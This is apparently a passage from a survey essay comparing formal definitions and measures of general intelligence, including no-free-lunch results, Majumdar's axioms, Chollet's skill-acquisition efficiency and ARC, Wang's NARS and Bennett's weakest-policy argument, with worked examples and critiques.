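Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Because 16 inputs remain unseen, 19^16 rules fit the data, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One of these rules sends x to the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19, so it sends 0 to 9. If every rule is equally likely, the answer most people would give, 0, is right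 one time in 19, the same as any other prediction.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner needs some initial bias even to discover from past problems which rules to expect. They imagine creatures that are each born with one rule and survive a day only if their rule gives the right answer for that day's number. After three days, every survivor's rule is right for 4, 8 and 11. But if the first generation contained every rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets through day four, so evolution also needs some initial bias to build on.

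The theorem depends on weighting all problems equally. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that nearly all possible datasets are patternless. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be generated by a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and used them to train neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned well enough to yield mathematical guarantees of their accuracy on new cases, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training.

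One learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well in many real domains, though it will do badly on problems that are close to noise. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short programs, as Legg and Hutter do in their weights, but measure length relative to the information a learner already has. The theorem supports Majumdar's view that any claim of general learning ability presupposes some weighting of problems, but it gives no reason to think that the weightings people care about require different learners.

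### How relative is generality?

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can satisfy the axioms under one task distribution and fail them under another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. The agent then passes if the distribution puts all its weight on the first task and fails if it puts all its weight on the second.

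One broken axiom is enough to show that the agent fails, but showing that it qualifies requires checking all nine, which Majumdar's proof does not do. Setting a pass mark does not establish transfer or tool use, which require gains in score, and the proof does not mention calibration or composition. The theorem is still true, because a toy example can fill the gap. In this example, the agent scores 0.5 on the good task untrained, 0.8 after practice and 0.9 with a tool, with a pass mark of 0.7 and a required gain of 0.1. Combining the task with itself, or altering it, leaves the task unchanged, and the agent is rightly certain of success and never breaks a rule. It therefore satisfies all nine axioms on that task.

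However, we can learn little about realistic distributions from one with a single task. In a more realistic case, the office assistant lacks breadth in an office where 20 percent of the tasks are handwritten forms, but has it in every office where forms make up 5 percent or less. A claim about the assistant can therefore cover a range of distributions, and Majumdar allows this as long as someone specifies the range.

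In another theorem, Majumdar lets an opponent choose any weights for a finite list of tasks. The lowest average the opponent can force is the agent's score on its worst task. An agent that scores at least 0.8 on every task on the list therefore averages at least 0.8 under any weights. This counts against Majumdar's inference from the theorem that no claim to exceed a fixed average can be independent of the distribution. Such an agent may be hard to build, and the claim about it still depends on the list, but it doesn't require a distribution.

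Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive a category error, because they leave out the distribution. This is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it doesn't apply to Ben Mann's criterion, which takes its weights from the labour market.

### Small changes in the tasks

Majumdar's fragility theorem concerns small changes to μ, measured by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. For example, if forms rise from 1 to 3 percent of the office assistant's work and letters fall from 69 to 67 percent, the distance is 0.02.

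According to Majumdar, arbitrarily small shifts can destroy breadth if the agent fails even one task. The proof moves a share η of the weight onto such a task. But the theorem requires η to exceed δ, the failure rate that the axiom allows, so the proof doesn't cover arbitrarily small shifts. With δ at 5 percent, for example, it covers only values of η above 0.05.

The office assistant fails 1 percent of the time, four percentage points below the 5 percent limit. A shift of size *d* can raise its failure rate by at most *d*, so no shift below 0.04 can make it lose breadth. An arbitrarily small shift would be enough only if the agent already failed exactly 5 percent of its tasks. Real shifts may well be larger than 0.04. Moving the program to the office with 20 percent forms is a shift of at least 0.19, so fragility can be a serious practical problem even though the theorem overstates it.

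Majumdar could have made a better case with the calibration axiom, which applies to every range of confidence values, however rarely the agent uses them. Suppose the agent reports 97 percent confidence only on one unusual kind of task, and always fails it. If μ gives that kind of task no weight, the axiom holds. If μ gives it any weight, even one in a billion, the axiom fails, because the agent is wrong every time it reports 97 percent. But this fragility comes from the axiom's very strict wording, and applying the axiom only to ranges the agent uses with some minimum frequency would remove it.

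The theorem on robustness has the same flaw as the one on breadth. The last step of its proof works only if the axiom allows no failures. Majumdar concludes that robustness fails if some alteration harms a nonzero share of tasks, but an alteration that harms 1 percent of tasks does not violate an axiom that allows 5 percent.

### Transfer and testing

Majumdar also presents a limit on transfer. If an agent practises on *n* tasks and retains an amount of information *I* about them, its average score on those tasks differs from its average on new ones by at most √(2I/n), in expectation. With 1,000 practice tasks and *I* equal to 5, the limit is 0.1. This is a standard guard against mistaking memorisation for skill. It limits only the gap between the two averages, not how well an agent can do on new tasks. Majumdar concludes that gains in practice are poor evidence when *I* is small, but this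 gets the inequality backwards, because a smaller *I* forces the two averages closer together.

A bound in the appendix does apply to transfer itself, but it cannot be right. It limits the benefit of earlier tasks by the information they carry about which task comes next. The transfer axiom specifies that tasks are independent random draws, so that information is zero. Practice could then never help, and no agent would satisfy the axiom. But practice can help with independent tasks, for instance if they are all in Finnish and the agent has to learn the language.

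Another theorem is meant to show that no finite test can reliably determine whether an agent satisfies the axioms when μ is unknown. Majumdar compares a distribution on which the agent never fails with one that gives more than 5 percent of the weight to a task it fails. But 100 random tasks from the second distribution will include the failed task with a probability above 99 percent, so an evaluator can easily tell the two distributions apart. The theorem's inequality does not follow from the bound Majumdar derives.

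A weaker version of the claim is correct. No test can reliably distinguish an agent that fails 5 percent of its tasks from one that fails 5.0001 percent. Agents with failure rates well above or below 5 percent are much easier to classify. An evaluator who runs 200 tasks and accepts up to ten failures will reject an agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent less than once in 10,000 tests, and will accept one with a rate of 10 percent about once in 100.

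### Rice's theorem and self-certification

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no program can certify AGI, and therefore that an agent can't certify itself. The claim rests on *Rice's theorem*, which is about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

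The proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a program ever stops. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program plays legal chess. Take a program P and write a new program that runs P and then plays legal chess. The new program plays legal chess if and only if P stops. Checking it would therefore determine whether P stops, for any P, so no such checker can exist.

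Majumdar argues that Rice's theorem applies because the AGI predicate depends only on behaviour, and some agents satisfy it while others don't. But the theorem's proof needs a program that can run another program for as long as that program takes. Majumdar's agents have a time limit, so a checker can run an agent up to that limit, say a million steps, and see what it does. Majumdar's appendix treats an agent that exceeds its limit as a computation that never ends, but the checker can count the steps, stop at the limit and record a failure.

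With a finite set of tasks and a time limit, a checker can in principle run the agent on every task, for every possible outcome of any random choices, and calculate every quantity in the axioms. This might be practical for a few thousand short tasks. If each task takes 300 bits to describe, there can be more tasks than atoms in the observable universe, and the calculation would take far too much computation to carry out, although the problem is still decidable.

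A checker can't run infinitely many tasks. But if μ is computable, some finite set of tasks carries all but an arbitrarily small share of the weight. If the checker can calculate the agent's performance on each task, it can therefore approximate the quantities in the breadth axiom to any desired precision. It may still be unable to decide whether an agent passes when the agent is exactly on a threshold, such as one that fails precisely 5 percent of its tasks. This undecidability matters little to anyone who would accept a close approximation.

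Even a valid undecidability result would rule out less than Majumdar suggests. It concerns a procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, whereas a system that wants to certify itself needs the answer for only one. A system that rewrites itself can also be cautious, accepting a new version only if it can prove that the version qualifies, and turning down some good ones along the way. Rice's theorem permits such a checker. It therefore does not show that recursive self-improvement based on self-certification is "ill-posed", as Majumdar puts it. (Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, is a separate obstacle.)

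What remains of the conclusion mostly concerns limited resources. Majumdar generally holds the certifier to the same budget as the agent, so a system with a one-hour budget can't test itself on a million tasks that each take an hour. It can test itself on a sample, but the result applies only to the distribution the sample came from. If users bring different tasks next year, the certificate won't cover them. An outside evaluator has the same problem, even with a much larger budget.

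### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the common practice of explaining "general" by pointing to humans. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Chess feels harder than walking, but it proved much easier for computers, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but a program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

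One of the co-authors, the Turing Prize winner Yann LeCun, had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat around the tasks it learns, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

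A laptop is a Turing machine in the same approximate sense as a brain, but it cannot perform a task until someone writes a program for it. Hassabis needs the stronger claim that a brain can *learn* anything computable, and universality alone does not establish that.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true of people, but also of every other physical system. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each string of 30 bits must specify about a billion answers, so a typical rule takes about a billion bits to write down. Nearly all such rules are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. If we count them all equally, as the uniform average behind the no-free-lunch theorem does, nothing can be general.

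The two sides therefore agree that humans have limits, but disagree about whether the word "general" allows for them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes writers who call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and think the term can be useful without an exact boundary. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this kind of reasoning circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then uses humans as the model of it. They accept that their objection is partly about words, but argue that a badly named goal can lead a field to imitate people when it could aim for something better.

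### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI) as the goal. An SAI can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of tasks, which would never be complete.

They arrive at SAI by rejecting other definitions as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They call the Legg-Hutter definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment; energy spread over infinitely many tasks, they argue, leaves almost none for each. But the Legg-Hutter score has no pass mark, and its weights shrink as environments get more complex, so an agent can concentrate on the environments that count most. They call Google's definition,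 matching humans at nearly any cognitive task, inconsistent because a system that covers only human cognitive tasks is not general.

SAI is hardly narrower than the definitions it is meant to replace, since it covers every task that humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the charge of inconsistency by not calling it general, and the charge of infeasibility by asking a system to learn the tasks without having to master them all at once. Asking only for learning addresses the problem of limited memory, since a system could learn one job, forget it and learn another, but it does not address the no-free-lunch theorem, on which they also rely, because that theorem is about learning.

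The proposed measure also needs a task distribution. Suppose one system takes 2 hours to surpass humans at chess and 200 hours at plumbing, while another takes 20 hours for each. With equal weights, the averages are 101 and 20 hours, so the second system learns faster. If chess gets 95 percent of the weight, the averages are 11.9 and 20 hours, so the first does. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but leave its definition to others, mentioning economic value and societal agreement as options. Any definition would determine part of what Majumdar calls μ.

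They advise building specialist systems. They doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as two separate systems could, and they cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress on protein structures by concentrating on that problem. They accept that a single system could match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialised part of itself. This concession makes the advice hard to test, because any successful generalist could be a collection of specialists inside.

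### Measuring generality separately from capability

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues keep the word "general" but make it a matter of degree. They call an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They use a separate term, *capability*, for how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets.

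They start with a measure of difficulty, *h*, and plot ψ(h), the agent's average performance on tasks of each difficulty. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second integral, M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, gives more weight to success on hard tasks. The two together define the *spread*, and generality is its inverse:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

If an agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Gaps among the easier tasks, with successes further up, increase the spread. Four imaginary agents illustrate this on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10:

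| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Upside-down | Only tasks from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Modest | Everything up to 1 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

If the test had equally many tasks at each level, an ordinary average would give the first three agents the same score. The modest agent is like an assistant that can do a wide range of very simple tasks. The method also detects neglected subjects without anyone having to list them first, since an agent that fails a whole category of problems will usually have gaps at every difficulty.

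Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines, often using a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. On a test of filling in missing letters in a series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 human participants. The programs solved some hard series but missed easy ones that followed other patterns. In an object-recognition test, humans were both more capable and more general than macaques and six neural networks. But on a benchmark of small reinforcement-learning environments, a group of simple learning programs was about as capable as the humans and more general. Among 496 people who solved mazes, capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03), which supports treating them as separate quantities.

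The results depend on how one measures difficulty. For 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that accounts for running time, and it predicted fairly well which series people found hard. They hope that a universal measure of difficulty might be possible.

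The choice of difficulty measure also affects the dispute over whether humans are general. If difficulty means how many people fail a task, a robot that plays grandmaster chess but can't cross a room looks uneven, because it can do a hard task but not an easy one. If difficulty means how much computing a task takes, the same is true of a person who crosses the room easily but loses to a simple chess program.

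The metric also covers only the tasks in the test. A program that solves every letter series up to some difficulty gets a perfect generality score on that test, even if it can do nothing else. In their experiments, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured only skills the agents already had. They think the same method could measure the ability to learn new skills, but the difficulty of a learning task would depend on what the learner already knows and how much teaching it gets.

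## Wang, Chollet and Bennett: adapting with limited resources

The AI researchers Pei Wang, François Chollet and Michael Timothy Bennett each base their definition of intelligence on the ability to learn new skills. All three hold that playing chess superbly shows skill, which a machine can have without being intelligent.

### Wang: insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it already knows a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A person choosing a career has neither, but a computer sorting a list of names has both, so Wang calls what the computer does computation.

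An intelligent system, in Wang's sense, works under three conditions:

- It is *finite*. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to decide what to spend them on.
- It works in *real time*. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while it is busy, and a solution loses value the longer it takes.
- It is *open*. Nothing restricts the content of its tasks, as long as they arrive in a form it can take in. A new fact may contradict its beliefs, and a new job may be beyond its skills.

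A hotel receptionist works under all three conditions. The phone rings while a guest is waiting, and either the caller or the guest may ask for something no one has asked for before. A chess program with a clock is finite and has deadlines, but it is not open, because it only receives chess positions. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already described how people make do with limited information and computing power. Wang prefers "insufficient" to "limited" because a system with limited resources could refuse every task beyond its reach, which an open system can't do.

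Wang defines adaptation as a system using its past experience to predict the future and decide how to allocate its resources. This must happen within a single system's lifetime, which rules out evolution. An attempt counts as adaptation whatever its result. A shopkeeper who stocks umbrellas after a wet spring and then loses money in a drought has still adapted, because the decision was reasonable given the shopkeeper's experience.

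Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), follows this definition. It can revise any of its beliefs and tracks the evidence for each one, since nine successes in ten trials are weaker support than 900 in 1,000. It divides its time among tasks by priority. Because its beliefs and priorities keep changing, it may answer the same question differently at different times. Wang doesn't recommend NARS for problems that already have an efficient algorithm.

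This is very different from AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises the Legg-Hutter score. Wang objects that AIXI has unlimited computing power, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best. He also argues, less convincingly, that an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework can change its rewards but not its environment. The rule that governs the environment's responses is fixed, but those responses can depend on everything the agent has done, so if the agent destroys a bridge, the bridge may be gone later.

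Wang's definition separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones and also allows for degrees of intelligence. He writes that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", so a sorting program has no intelligence, however useful it is. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) says that one version of NARS is more intelligent than another if, other things being equal, it can express more, can draw more kinds of inference, or has more senses. This gives only a *partial order*, in which some pairs can't be ranked, such as a version that reasons better and one that has better sensors. Wang suggests that a system's "IQ" could be the percentage of compared systems that it beats, which would change as new systems were added to the comparison.

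### The commentaries on Wang's paper

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published the paper and followed it with commentaries. Several commentators ask whether trying to adapt should be enough. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) takes up the view of McCarthy, one of AI's founders, that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The shopkeeper with the umbrellas does less well by that standard, because it requires the ability to achieve goals and not only an attempt to adapt.

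Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, also want success to count for more, and describe two intelligent systems that Wang's definition might leave out. A *Resilient Expert* has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close when they navigate, because they use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements. A *Fragile Genius* does something brilliantly but copes badly with shortages, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin think most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few could find food or build a shelter without society.

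The composer is a weaker counterexample than the Resilient Expert. Wang counts the attempt, so a composer who keeps trying to cook and failing still qualifies, and no known procedure produces a great symphony anyway. Wang also notes that a system may have enough knowledge for some tasks as long as it lacks enough overall, which answers the objection about the bee. But Crosby and Shevlin's Resilient Expert has plenty of knowledge in every domain. Under Wang's definition it is no more intelligent than a sorting program, even if it learned everything it knows. Wang could reply that nothing in an open world ever reaches that position. That may well be true, but then the definition depends on a fact about the world as well as on the system.

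Stone (2020) objects in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* that Wang says a good definition should be exact, yet needs two and a half pages to explain "insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter's formula needs explaining too, but once they have fixed a reference machine, their explanation determines a number for every agent, whereas two careful readers of Wang could disagree about whether a given program is open. Wang accepts some of this, since he thinks no definition of intelligence can be completely formal. Stone prefers a broad definition of AI that leaves room for many research programmes, including Wang's.

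Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition the most important to date but finds "adaptation" too loose, because species adapt, and in a sense so does sand poured into a bucket. He requires adaptation to be "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or someone else can impose arbitrary conditions on it, such as doing the dishes before noon without breaking any. Wang had already excluded evolution and sand by requiring an information-processing system that learns within its own lifetime, so Thórisson's real addition is a requirement about goals. Without it, a system that adapts constantly but can't take an instruction would meet Wang's definition.

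Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that Wang defines only intelligence, not AI, and offers only a theory of intelligence. Wang's definition easily extends to AI if "artificial" just means "made by people", as Thórisson takes it to. The point about theory seems right, but it applies to most proposals in this field.

### Chollet: how much skill for how much teaching

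*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The comparison has to control for knowledge and experience because a developer with unlimited amounts of either can produce high skill in a system that barely generalises.

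Chollet also ranks systems by how far they generalise. In Xu and Ren's summary (*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, 2022), a sorting algorithm doesn't generalise at all, and most machine learning systems generalise within one well-defined task. Systems at the next level can handle surprises across a family of related tasks. Chollet uses the word "intelligence" only for systems that can handle surprises across tasks and domains nobody specified in advance.

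The core of his formula, for one task and one course of training, is a fraction:

score = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities are defined using Kolmogorov complexity. Let *s* be the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard, and let K(s | y) be the length of the shortest program that produces *s* given *y* as input.

- *Generalisation difficulty* is K(s | t) / K(s), where *t* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If *t* already contains everything in *s*, the difficulty is zero, because the task requires nothing beyond the examples.
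- *Priors* are the share of *s* that the system contains before training, (K(s) − K(s | initial system)) / K(s).
- *Experience* is the information about *s* that the training data offer the system at each step and that it doesn't yet have, added up over all steps and divided by K(s).

Chollet averages over a set of tasks, called the *scope*. He weights each task by the value of being skilled at it, and also averages over different courses of training. A task that the system never learns to the required standard adds nothing.

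Suppose that the shortest solution to some task is 1,000 bits long, and compare four imaginary systems:

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.05 |
| Learner with examples of nearly everything | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 |

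The quick learner absorbs 800 bits of useful information the first time it sees them. The slow learner absorbs only a tenth of what it is missing on each pass through the same examples. Whatever it fails to absorb counts again on the next pass, so over many passes its experience approaches 8,000 bits. The third system learns as quickly as the first, but its examples cover almost every situation it will meet, which leaves little to generalise to. If they covered every situation, it would score zero however well it performed. A system that gains its skill from unlimited data therefore scores low because the data leave less to generalise to and, if it learns slowly, because it also accumulates more experience.

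The last row shows a problem with the formula. Chollet wants to stop developers from achieving skill through built-in knowledge, but priors can't exceed 1, so a program that contains the whole solution scores as well as the quick learner. The formula separates the two only if the scope includes tasks that the programmer didn't foresee, which the quick learner might learn and the other program would fail. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the scope, and on keeping it secret from developers.

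*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) argues that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is also more general, because it can acquire a broader range of skills. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a system can have a high average efficiency by learning one family of tasks very efficiently and hardly learning the others. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but accepts that it is one way in which intelligence appears.

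Chollet measures intelligence on a scale, relative to a given scope of tasks. Setting a threshold for AGI on that scale requires a comparison, and Chollet recommends comparing machines with humans who start from similar basic knowledge. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead sets its threshold by how fast a system learns, without adjusting for what the system's builders put in.

### What nobody can compute, and the ARC tests

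Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, and every term in the fraction depends on it. Nobody knows the shortest program that drives a car or writes a decent letter, or how many bits of it a newborn already has. The weights on tasks are a matter of judgement. The choice of programming language also matters, although less than it does for Legg and Hutter, whose weights depend on it exponentially. A ten-bit translator between languages would change the generalisation difficulty of a 1,000-bit solution by only about one percentage point, provided the same programs remained the shortest.

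Chollet made a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to use in place of a calculation. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape or continuing a pattern until it reaches a wall. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet designed ARC to hold constant the factors that the formula would measure. To control for priors, he limited the tasks to basic ideas he expects everyone to have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so knowing English or history doesn't help. To control for experience, he provided only a few examples with each task. To make generalisation difficult, he used a new rule for each task and kept some tasks hidden from developers as well as their systems.

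An ARC score still measures skill. It is evidence of efficient learning only as long as the controls work, and a developer can weaken them by training on millions of generated puzzles like the test's. No one can tell from the score alone how much practice went into it. Xu and Ren describe a related problem, which they call "the trap of developers' experience". Once developers have seen a problem, they can build their own solution into the program, and the next good result may reflect their intelligence rather than the program's. New tasks make the test useful again for a while. ARC-AGI-3, the version used for the 2026 scores, replaces the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions.

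Wang agrees with Chollet that a test of intelligence should measure the acquisition of skills, but he finds ARC too specific to use on NARS because the benchmark is entirely visual. A system that learns quickly from text or touch could fail it simply because it can't process visual input.

### Bennett: the artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, starts from Wang's definition and objects to Chollet's. He argues that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all rate software alone, although software does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the result counts as success depends on the world, including the people who judge it. The same program can succeed with one set of hardware or judges and fail with another. Bennett calls rating software alone *computational dualism*, after Descartes' separation of mind from body.

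Bennett therefore describes body, environment and goals together as a task. System A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task B does, and others. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

This sets a threshold on another partial order. If a machine can prove theorems that no chemist could prove but can't handle a pipette, neither the machine nor a chemist can complete all the other's tasks, so Bennett's comparison doesn't rank them. To decide whether the machine is an AGI, we would have to specify which scientist to compare it with, and whether "at least as generally" requires completing all of that scientist's tasks or only a similar breadth of tasks.

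### Why the weakest policy might generalise best

Bennett's best-known formal result is about choosing between policies that fit the same experience. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) sets out the definitions. A body has a finite *vocabulary*, which determines the *statements* it can express by its state and behaviour. A *task* consists of inputs and the correct outputs for them. A *policy* is a statement that constrains the outputs. It is correct if it permits all the correct outputs, and no others, from those available given the inputs. Learning means choosing a policy that is correct for the task so far, in the hope that it will also be correct for the larger task that contains it.

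Several policies usually fit the same history. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned that red and blue mugs belong on the top shelf and that leaving them on the floor is wrong. Both "put any mug on the top shelf" and "put coloured mugs on the top shelf" fit this history. "Put anything anywhere" does not, because it permits leaving the red mug on the floor. Bennett advises choosing the *weakest* correct policy, the one that rules out the least, so the robot should prefer "any mug" to "coloured mugs".

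Now take four statements the robot has not yet met, one each for putting a green mug, a white mug, a clear glass mug and a plate on the top shelf. Each may or may not be a correct output in the larger task, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible extensions of the task. The "any mug" policy permits the three mug statements, so it works in the 2³ = 8 extensions where the plate statement is not a correct output. If every extension is equally likely, the policy generalises with probability 8/16. The "coloured mugs" policy permits only the green mug statement, so it works only if that is the sole new correct output or there are none, which gives 2/16. In general, each additional unseen statement that a policy permits doubles its probability of generalising.

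The assumption of equal likelihood is odd in a theory of learning, because it gives each unseen statement an even chance of being correct, whatever the robot has seen. The robot could learn nothing about a third mug from seeing two coloured mugs on the shelf. With other probabilities, a weaker policy can be less likely to generalise. For example, one policy permits the two familiar mugs and, of the four new statements, only the plate. If there is a 90 percent chance that the plate is the only new correct output, and the other 15 extensions share the rest equally, this policy has about a 91 percent chance of generalising, while the weaker policy "any mug" has about a 5 percent chance.

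That can't happen when "any mug" is compared with "coloured mugs", because "any mug" permits everything "coloured mugs" does. If a policy can fail only by forbidding something correct, "any mug" is at least as good under any probabilities. But a policy can also fail by permitting something wrong. If the clear glass mug would shatter on the top shelf, for example, "any mug" is incorrect by Bennett's own definition. The count of 16 covers what might turn out to be correct, but not what might be available and wrong.

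Counting both kinds of error changes the result. Suppose each of the four statements is equally likely to be unavailable in the larger task, available and correct, or available and wrong, independently of the others. A statement the policy permits causes a failure only if it is available and wrong, and one it forbids only if it is available and correct. The policy therefore has a 2/3 chance of avoiding failure on each statement, so every policy that fits the history generalises with a probability of 16/81, or about 20 percent. Weak and strong policies do equally well, much as all learning methods do under the no-free-lunch theorem. Bennett's advantage for weak policies therefore depends on assuming that wrongly permitting something is rarer, or matters less, than wrongly forbidding it.

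That may often be a fair assumption, and experiments can test it without the proof. Bennett reports that, on binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest policy improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 percent over choosing the simplest (about two to six times the rate). This is good evidence that weakness can be a better guide than brevity, but it comes from one small domain with exact rules, so we can infer little from it about settings like kitchens.

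Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. If the robot's sensors distinguish five kinds of plate, a policy that permits plates has five statements instead of one, and may become the weakest policy without any change in what the robot does. Bennett would reply that the body determines the vocabulary, so nobody can choose it for convenience the way they can choose a reference machine. That is an advantage when comparing policies for one robot, but it helps less when comparing two robots with different bodies.

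### One new task, or tasks without end

Adapting quickly to a new task and continuing to adapt are separate abilities. For example, two programs might each process one tax return an hour under rules that change every 100 hours, getting none right while they learn. The first learns the initial rules in an hour and then gets 90 percent of returns right, but it never learns again and gets 30 percent right after each later change. The second takes ten hours to learn each set of rules and then also gets 90 percent right. Under the first set of rules, the fast learner gets about 89 returns right and the slow one 81. After ten sets, the totals are about 359 and 810.

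Chollet's formula favours the fast learner if each set of rules is a separate task, because each task begins with the system in its original state. The scope could include "keep up with changing tax rules" as a single long task, but the definition doesn't require it. Bennett's definition doesn't require endless learning either. He looks for a policy that will still be correct when the task grows, and a robot that found it would not need to revise it.

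Wang does require it. In his 2022 paper he plots a system's problem-solving ability against time. For an ordinary program the line is flat. For machine learning as usually practised, it rises and then levels off when training ends. For a system that adapts in his sense, it keeps rising at a roughly constant rate, and Wang identifies intelligence with the slope. The slope is a poor measure in a changing world. The slow tax program returns to the same 90 percent after every change, so its long-run line is also flat, even though it never stops learning. The slope also measures improvement, whereas in 2019 Wang had said that adaptation is an attempt that may even make things worse.

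Xu and Ren propose a test to tell these cases apart. They would generate artificial worlds whose laws of cause and effect partly change over time, so that developers couldn't use their own experience to prepare a system for them. They would then measure how fast a system adapts, how well it eventually performs, and how far its performance drops when the laws change. The fast tax program would do well on speed and then fail to recover, which neither a single exam nor an average slope would show clearly. The proposal is only a design, and although Xu and Ren want to combine the three measurements into one number, they don't say how. Their choice would determine how much speed counts relative to endurance.

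NARS acquires its beliefs and skills from experience and can revise all of them, but its rules of inference are mostly built in, with a few adjustable settings. Wang doubts that a system whose rate of adaptation keeps growing is realistic. He thinks talk of an AI improving its own intelligence is meaningless until someone clearly defines "improving intelligence".

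## The Gödel machine: self-improvement by proof

The idea that a machine could improve its own intelligence is older than the term AGI. In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition, much like the one in OpenAI's Charter, compares a machine with people. Self-improvement is his prediction about what a machine that met the definition would do, not part of the definition itself.

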